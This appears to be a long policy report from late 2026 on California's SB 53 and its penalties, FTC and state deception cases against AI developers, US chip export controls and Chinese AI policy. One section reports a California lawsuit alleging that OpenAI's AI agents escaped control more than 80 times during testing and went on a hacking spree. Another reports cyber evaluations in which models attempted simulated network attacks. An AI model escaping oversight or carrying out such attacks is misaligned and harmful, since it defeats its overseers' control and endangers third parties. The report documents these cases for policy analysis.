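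Whether a penalty deters a developer depends on how it compares with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a framework requires Anthropic to hold back a model for a week, and the delay would cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue (an invented share), or about $13 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to win the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, Anthropic would save $12 million by releasing the model on time. If the chance of that penalty were one in four, the expected fine would be $250,000.

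The same fine can still enforce duties that cost little to meet. A company can write and publish a framework for well under $1 million, so it has little reason to risk the penalty. We should therefore expect SB 53 to make companies publish documents but to do much less to make them delay a release. Experience so far is consistent with that, although the law is less than a year old.

Repeated violations could raise the total, but the law doesn't specify whether a company that ignores its framework for three months has committed one violation or many. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum fine for 90 days would be $90 million, about half a day of Anthropic's revenue. Fines of this size would embarrass the company more than they would hurt its finances.

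Embarrassment may be a larger penalty than the fine. A finding that a developer broke its safety framework would give business customers a reason to ask questions and would help anyone else who wanted to sue. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and investors will want to know about legal proceedings that could affect its business. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over documents. The cost of these pressures is harder to estimate than a fine, and a company can decide it can survive them, as xAI evidently did when it missed its deadlines in 2025. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, which took its best model off the market for more than two weeks, probably cost the company far more than any likely fine under SB 53.

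### Which models does SB 53 cover?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If he counted operations the way SB 53 does, the law's main requirements did not apply to those models.

Under the statute, a developer counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train an original model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither figure reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the finished model. If the company makes another model from the same original with only 1 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement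 learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the law does not cover it.

Whether a Claude model falls under SB 53 therefore depends on what Kaplan included. If he left out reinforcement learning, or counted only the latest changes to an older model, some models below his threshold could be above the law's. If he counted everything, the law doesn't cover those models. The law also doesn't list the computing power used to generate training data with another model among what counts toward its limit, so a company could use such data to build a very capable model that stays under the limit.

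Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's word "most" suggests that it had. But SB 53 requires a framework, a report at release and incident reports only for models above the threshold. For other models, it encourages companies to report incidents. The whistleblower rules protect warnings about any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

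The European rules are less likely to miss these models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it counts the computing power used to generate training data toward that total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

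### Older laws against deception

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) states that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53.

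The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company removed safeguards during tests and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which resembles a violation of SB 53. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, but it does not need one if it can prove deception.

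That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, under this law and a related one on advertising. A company that repeats a false safety claim to millions of customers could in principle face a much larger penalty than the $1 million SB 53 allows. Under nuisance law, a court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

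The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 had not made public. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. The court has not ruled on the state's claims. They show that legal powers to demand information work slowly against a company that resists.

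The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take a similar approach nationally. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* links California's subpoena to reports of a growing FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

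The FTC can act without an AI law because federal law already bans deceptive business practices. The commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release and then skips the tests, the claim could be illegal, even though the developer was free not to make it. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for years and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

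This approach would cover promises that Anthropic leaves out of its legal framework, and models below California's compute threshold. But the FTC would have to show that a technical promise, such as one about protecting weights from foreign governments, mattered to ordinary customers. It also cannot easily punish a company that promises nothing. Developers worried about deception cases could respond by keeping their promises or by writing vaguer ones.

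By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no case against either company. The European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and appears not to have fined any.

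## Have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI?

The chip controls have very probably left Chinese developers with much less computing power than they would otherwise have. Their best models trail the best American ones by only about seven months on most measures, but nobody knows how long that gap would be without the controls. Chinese customers have moved many orders to Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which don't yet make nearly enough chips to replace the missing imports.

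### From fewer chips to weaker models

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, often tens of thousands, working together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US government tries to keep those chips out of China by refusing export licences. It also restricts what a Chinese factory would need to make its own, including high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon.

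A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or spend longer training a large one. It can also run fewer experiments, so its researchers find better methods more slowly. Answering users' questions takes chips too, so a company short of them must turn customers away, charge more or take chips from its researchers.

Each of these steps can fail. Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them in other countries or buy domestic ones. They can also find algorithms that need less computing power, or train a model on an American model's answers.

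### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first rules |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights |
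| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |

The 2022 rules covered chips that had both high processing power and fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and legally sold China the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, for about a year. After the 2023 rules covered those chips too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has far less processing power than its best chips but fast memory, making it better suited to running AI models for users than to training them.

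The H200 is several times as powerful as the H20, so allowing its sale was a large concession. But Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order the chip, and then could do so only for specific institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware. By then, Beijing was discouraging purchases of American chips.

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, so the rule covers data centres much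 too small to train a frontier model. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't have affected any model released so far.

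McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations), expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write some of the policy into law by keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

These reversals make the controls harder to evaluate. Chinese developers could legally buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 for much of the time since, and they could rent better chips abroad throughout. The evidence is therefore about a partial restriction that changed often, and a stricter or steadier one might have had different effects.

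### Do Chinese developers have less compute?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share had been falling. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

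The estimate for China counts chips bought by customers on the mainland, so it leaves out chips they rent abroad and probably many smuggled ones. To add up different chips, researchers usually convert each into a number of H100s based on its peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but cautions that peak speed is an incomplete measure, because a chip with slow memory or poor software may spend much of its time waiting for data.

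China's share could have fallen even without the controls. American companies have spent heavily on data centres since 2023, and Chinese developers have less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But the controls may be partly responsible for that low revenue, because a company without enough chips can't serve more users.

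Chinese executives have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a developer known for capable models that are cheap to run. He said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. DeepSeek said its V3.2 model, released that December, had narrower general knowledge because it was trained with less compute.

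In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers devoted huge amounts of compute to research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute just to meet existing demand. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

Chinese companies had reasons not to report a chip shortage. Tencent's shareholders would have preferred to hear about growth, and Beijing would like companies to say that domestic chips are good enough. An executive might still exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or to persuade Washington to relax the rules, but orders for Nvidia's H200 also suggest that demand was real. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies wanted more than two million H200s for 2026, nearly three times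 what Nvidia had in stock. Some may have ordered more than they needed because they expected Nvidia to ration supplies.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting its AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He could not or would not tell senators how many chips had reached China, a question McGuire calls the most important of the hearing.

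The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling would hardly matter at the bottom of that range, but near the top it could supply several very large training clusters, and the controls would have kept out far fewer chips than the sales figures suggest. The Financial Times reported that traders sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20.

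Smugglers typically buy through a company in a third country or misdescribe the goods. In October 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Cases like this show that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but not what share of it the authorities catch.

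Senators mostly asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. McGuire describes how it grew, drawing on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, Megaspeed's owner transferred it to a new Singapore company. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

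Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. In his written statement to the committee, Jensen Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also wrote that Nvidia had developed software to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

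If the suspicions are right, the case weakens FDD's argument that smugglers can deliver only small, irregular batches, because companies could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips in the ordinary way through a firm that was Singaporean on paper.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing anything. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, listed such remote access alongside smuggling and the use of intermediaries in his opening remarks (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Much of this renting was probably legal until November 2026, although the new rule contains claims to the contrary, which Morrison Foerster describes as contestable. Because the rented chips stay outside China, a later rule can cut off access to them.

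### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies delivered about 1.65 million AI chips to the domestic market in 2025 and that Nvidia's share of that market fell below 60 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that its share was once 95 percent. Forkast puts Nvidia's remaining share at 8 percent, which is too far from the Tom's Hardware figure for both to describe the same sales over the same period. Market share also doesn't measure how much computing power China has, because if imports stopped, Huawei and its domestic rivals would hold the whole market but the total supply of chips would be much smaller.

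Total output is a better measure, and Huawei is far behind Nvidia on it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's 910C has nearly as much processing power as Nvidia's H100 and well above that of the H20, but slower memory than either. Chinese chips compete better at running AI models for users than at training them. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Huawei chips in 2025, but persistent technical problems led it to return to Nvidia chips for training. Zhipu's GLM-5, trained entirely on Chinese chips, suggests that Chinese engineers have since overcome some of these difficulties.

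The restrictions on chipmaking tools help explain why Huawei makes so few chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it has never shipped one to China. SMIC has produced fairly advanced chips with an older generation of ASML's machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. McGuire expects Congress to pass another bill, the MATCH Act, that would ban exports of the most capable of these older machines too.

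China still imports other chipmaking tools in large quantities. Chinese companies spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, a record and more than any other country's companies, according to the industry association SEMI. Some of this was probably stockpiling in case of stricter rules. The controls have therefore limited the kinds of chips China can make more than the number of factories it can build.

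Huawei's past output may also overstate what Chinese manufacturers can produce. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside one of Huawei's AI chips, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying the company. An intermediary had apparently placed the order. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks on such orders, so the next few years should be a better test of what China can produce alone.

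### How far behind are the models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that American developers have held the top score since 2023 and that Chinese models have matched it an average of seven months later. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026) used a different set of tests in April 2026 and put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. Its method treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

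1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore has a 50 percent chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

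By DeepSeek's own results, the model had matched American ones released only two months earlier. The choice of tests seems to explain most of the disagreement. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so unpublished tests are usually a better guide. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls and might want to find a large gap. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI's independent figure is similar.

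Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed to end the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in comparisons by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other software interfaces. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, of the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12.

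Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

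*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI and Barry, compares models with public weights to models whose developers keep the weights private. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures are a rough substitute for a comparison between countries.

| Comparison | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
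| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 |
| Public and private weights, general ability (Epoch AI) | Early 2026 | 4 on average |
| Public and private weights, hacking (Barry) | November 2026 | 6 to 7 |

These comparisons mostly use models that developers have released. In April 2026 Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so the best American model in existence was probably more than eight months ahead.

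*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show that models only a few percent apart on easy tests can differ greatly on hard ones.

### Why a small gap doesn't prove failure

A seven-month gap means the controls slowed China only if the gap would have been smaller without them. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't help much with this because it begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it includes no earlier trend that could show whether China was catching up.

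A delay of a given length also now represents more than twice the difference in ability that it did before September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 6 points a year on its index before then and have gained 14 points a year since. A seven-month delay equalled about 3.5 points at the old rate and equals about 8 at the new one.

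Developers who are behind have advantages that chip controls don't affect. They know which approaches worked, and they can read published research and train on a leading model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee's Republican leaders want stricter policies towards China, and it is hard to measure how much copying contributed to any model. But if the conclusion is right, better protection of American models might widen the gap between American and Chinese AI more than another chip rule would.

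The number of chips also matters after training, because it limits how many copies of a model a company can run. A company that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model can do more research, serve more customers or support more military hacking. Tests of a single model don't measure this capacity, which is probably what a chip shortage hurts most.

### What economists have measured

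In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere studied what export controls cost American companies. They compared suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had restricted with other firms, looking at share prices, sales relationships and finances before and after the restrictions. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected in the days around the announcement, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing later fell too.

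These suppliers went further than the rules required and also stopped selling to some Chinese companies that the government had not restricted. They did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries, which supports the critics who say that the controls deprive American suppliers of revenue that could have paid for research. But the study covers restrictions on named Chinese companies in many industries and does not measure the effect on Chinese AI.

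In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patent citations to measure how far Chinese and American technology had separated in each field. In fields where the two had separated more, Chinese companies produced more patents but became less productive and less valuable. This is consistent with companies spending money to reinvent things they could previously buy. But most of the data predate the chip controls, and companies can increase their patents without inventing anything useful.

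Restrictions that China imposed on others provide better evidence for the backfire argument. From 2010 it limited exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Laura Alfaro and colleagues found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that industries outside China that relied heavily on these metals responded with more innovation and more exports. Chinese chipmakers have the same incentive, but replacing an ASML machine is much harder than using less of a metal.

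### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Castro's argument that the controls backfired is stronger for companies than for the Chinese government. When companies moved their orders to Huawei, it gained customers with large budgets and difficult technical demands, along with engineers who had to make its software work. A government subsidy could not easily have provided either. Each reversal over the H20 and H200 gave buyers another reason not to depend on American supplies.

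To rebut this, defenders of the controls need to show that Huawei would have grown nearly as fast without them. FDD's point that China's chip drive began years earlier is not enough. The change in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market makes such growth without the controls hard to believe, although Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips accounts for some of that change.

To show that the controls have increased China's computing power so far, critics must show that they added more through domestic chips than they took away by restricting imports, not just that Huawei grew faster. Suppose that Huawei owes its entire 2026 output to the controls, and that other Chinese chipmakers together owe them as much again. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, that would still be less than 8 percent of Nvidia's output. China used to provide between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue,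 according to the company. Chinese buyers might not have kept up that share during the American spending boom, and they still get some chips legally or through smugglers. Even so, the controls have probably reduced China's computing power overall.

That could change in the 2030s, as Castro fears, if Huawei solves its problems with memory and manufacturing. Forecasts that far ahead are mostly guesswork, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 suggests that this change will not happen soon.

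Another version of the argument is that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. The main evidence is DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for about $5.6 million. Nvidia had slowed data exchange between those chips to comply with the 2022 rules, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and ran that communication alongside other work. They would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted chips.

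But the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, staff or the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek had also bought the H800s while selling them to China was still legal, so V3 shows how much a developer could do under the weak rules of 2022. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost fit the normal decline in training costs. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, but later measurements found a similar gap.

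Critics would need evidence that Chinese methods improved faster than those of American developers, who also want to save money, to show that scarcity caused the efficiency. This evidence is hard to collect because American companies publish little about their methods. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers with far more chips could use them too.

### Better algorithms and weaker controls

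Chip controls restrict one input to AI, computing power, and developers need less of it each year for the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute needed to train a model today could train an equally capable one about 27 months from now, without acquiring more chips.

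Two models from 2025 show how large such differences can be. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July, though it calls the estimate speculative. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used about 4 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November. Kimi scored only about 2 points lower on Epoch AI's index with less than a hundredth of the compute. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, and Moonshot had four more months of published research to draw on. But Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which also suggests that methods matter at least as much as scale.

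American developers also benefit from better algorithms, so the controls could preserve an American lead even as Chinese models improve. That lead may satisfy people who worry mainly about strategic competition, but it is less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous even if a rival's model is better.

In that case the controls can offer at most time to prepare. Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated network attack in April. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts in July, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Defenders therefore had about three months before this ability appeared in a model that Moonshot planned to let anyone download. A shortage of chips still limits how many copies of Kimi K3 a Chinese company can run, but an attacker elsewhere needs only enough chips to run one copy.

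## Do governments change course in response?

The chip controls depend on other governments, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict those companies, which is the clearest case of one country's controls changing another country's policy. China's government responded mainly by protecting its own chip industry, though in 2026 it also showed signs of worrying about AI itself. The American government moved towards reviewing new models that year, mostly because one of them was very good at hacking.

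A government can sign a declaration without changing what it does, just as a company can sign a pledge. Spending money, hiring staff, passing a law, or giving up exports is better evidence that a government has changed course. Even then, the motive may have little to do with AI risk, since a government might restrict a technology to help its own industry or to punish a rival.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the chip controls

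In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to anyone in China. In October 2022 the Biden administration announced much wider controls. It had consulted its allies but acted alone. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons: Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could before a ban, and American officials wanted to show that they wouldn't ask allies to bear costs that the United States refused to bear itself.

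This was a gamble because shutting American companies out of China might have given Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to compete with them. American companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch and Japanese had seen little point in spending billions to catch up. CSIS thought China would need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

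The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023 and kept its terms secret, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources said it covered advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and included a promise not to supply replacements for tools that American companies could no longer sell. The talks took a long time partly because of fears for ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon, according to TechSpot's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China*. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (2023) reported that governments also faced questions about whether they could legally impose such limits. Japan began controlling exports of 23 categories of equipment that July (TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*), and the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of ASML's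 machines in September.

American pressure almost certainly caused this. Both governments were obviously reluctant, yet they gave up sales by some of their most valuable companies within a year of the American rules. But they were mainly concerned about China's military and their alliance with Washington, so the case provides little evidence about whether governments will accept costs to prevent an AI catastrophe.

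### What the allies still allow

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that the allied rules had large gaps. The comparison below is based on *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025).

| Exports to China | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced tools | Barred | Barred, except some deep ultraviolet lithography machines |
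| Ordinary tools for advanced factories | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Maintenance at those factories | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Barred for most of them | Allowed, except parts designed for restricted tools |

Maintenance may matter most. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its deep ultraviolet machines running without ASML's engineers, and some allied companies still have staff at SMIC and Huawei factories. SMIC's most advanced factory has lost all access to American technology but has kept expanding with allied tools and servicing. McGuire also says allied companies replaced American suppliers at several advanced factories. If CSIS's sources were right about the 2023 agreement, it was partly meant to prevent such replacements.

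The United States can pressure allies to match its export controls. It claims the right to control foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain American technology, including advanced tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron, but it has exempted key allies. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extends its own rules to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would also restrict maintenance of the machines, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies this as the bill's critical provision.

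McGuire favours tighter controls and so has reason to stress the gaps in the existing ones. Still, the allies have left the most profitable remaining business largely unrestricted for three years, which suggests that they imposed about as many limits as Washington pressed for.

### Beijing turns American chips away

China's government objected for years to losing access to American chips, then stopped its own companies from buying them. When the US government allowed sales of the H20 chip again in 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. The US later approved sales of the more powerful H200 to ten Chinese companies, but none had received any by mid-May 2026 (Brookings, *Ball game's over*, 2026). According to CSIS, the Chinese government was also reportedly planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips.

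Retaliation doesn't explain this well. When China retaliates, the timing usually makes it clear. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States one day after Washington announced new chip controls. With the H200, by contrast, Beijing refused a chip that Washington had just agreed to sell.

Industrial policy is a much better explanation. Brookings compares the case to payment cards. In the early 2000s China refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, although their networks were better than China's UnionPay. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there in 2024, by which time UnionPay could match it. Beijing will evidently protect an infant industry even without safety concerns or US restrictions, since credit cards involved neither. It had also told telecom companies in 2024 to remove all foreign chips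 from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS.

The American controls nevertheless influenced the policy. Brookings thinks Chinese officials no longer trust American supplies after Washington's repeated reversals, and that this distrust makes it easier to justify asking companies to use worse chips. It also proposes that officials are confident Chinese engineers can work around the shortage, and that they believe spreading good-enough AI through the economy matters more than having the best model. None of the motives Brookings proposes is concern about what AI might do.

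On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim. But the draft would be an odd way to prevent misuse, because it covers a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad but not one that lets foreigners use the same model through a website or an app. It also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, although anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

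The draft is better suited to keeping valuable know-how under Chinese control. Beijing's order earlier in the year that Meta undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, suggests the same aim. Exporters already have to register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so the draft has had some effect before becoming final.

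### Is Beijing worried about AI itself?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams, much as companies had promised in Seoul seven months earlier. The similarity is some evidence that the idea spread from abroad. But the promises were voluntary, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework by the deadline.

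The Chinese government's documents have become more specific. A national standards committee published an AI safety framework in 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework, which is guidance rather than law, lists loss of control and help with weapons among the risks. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

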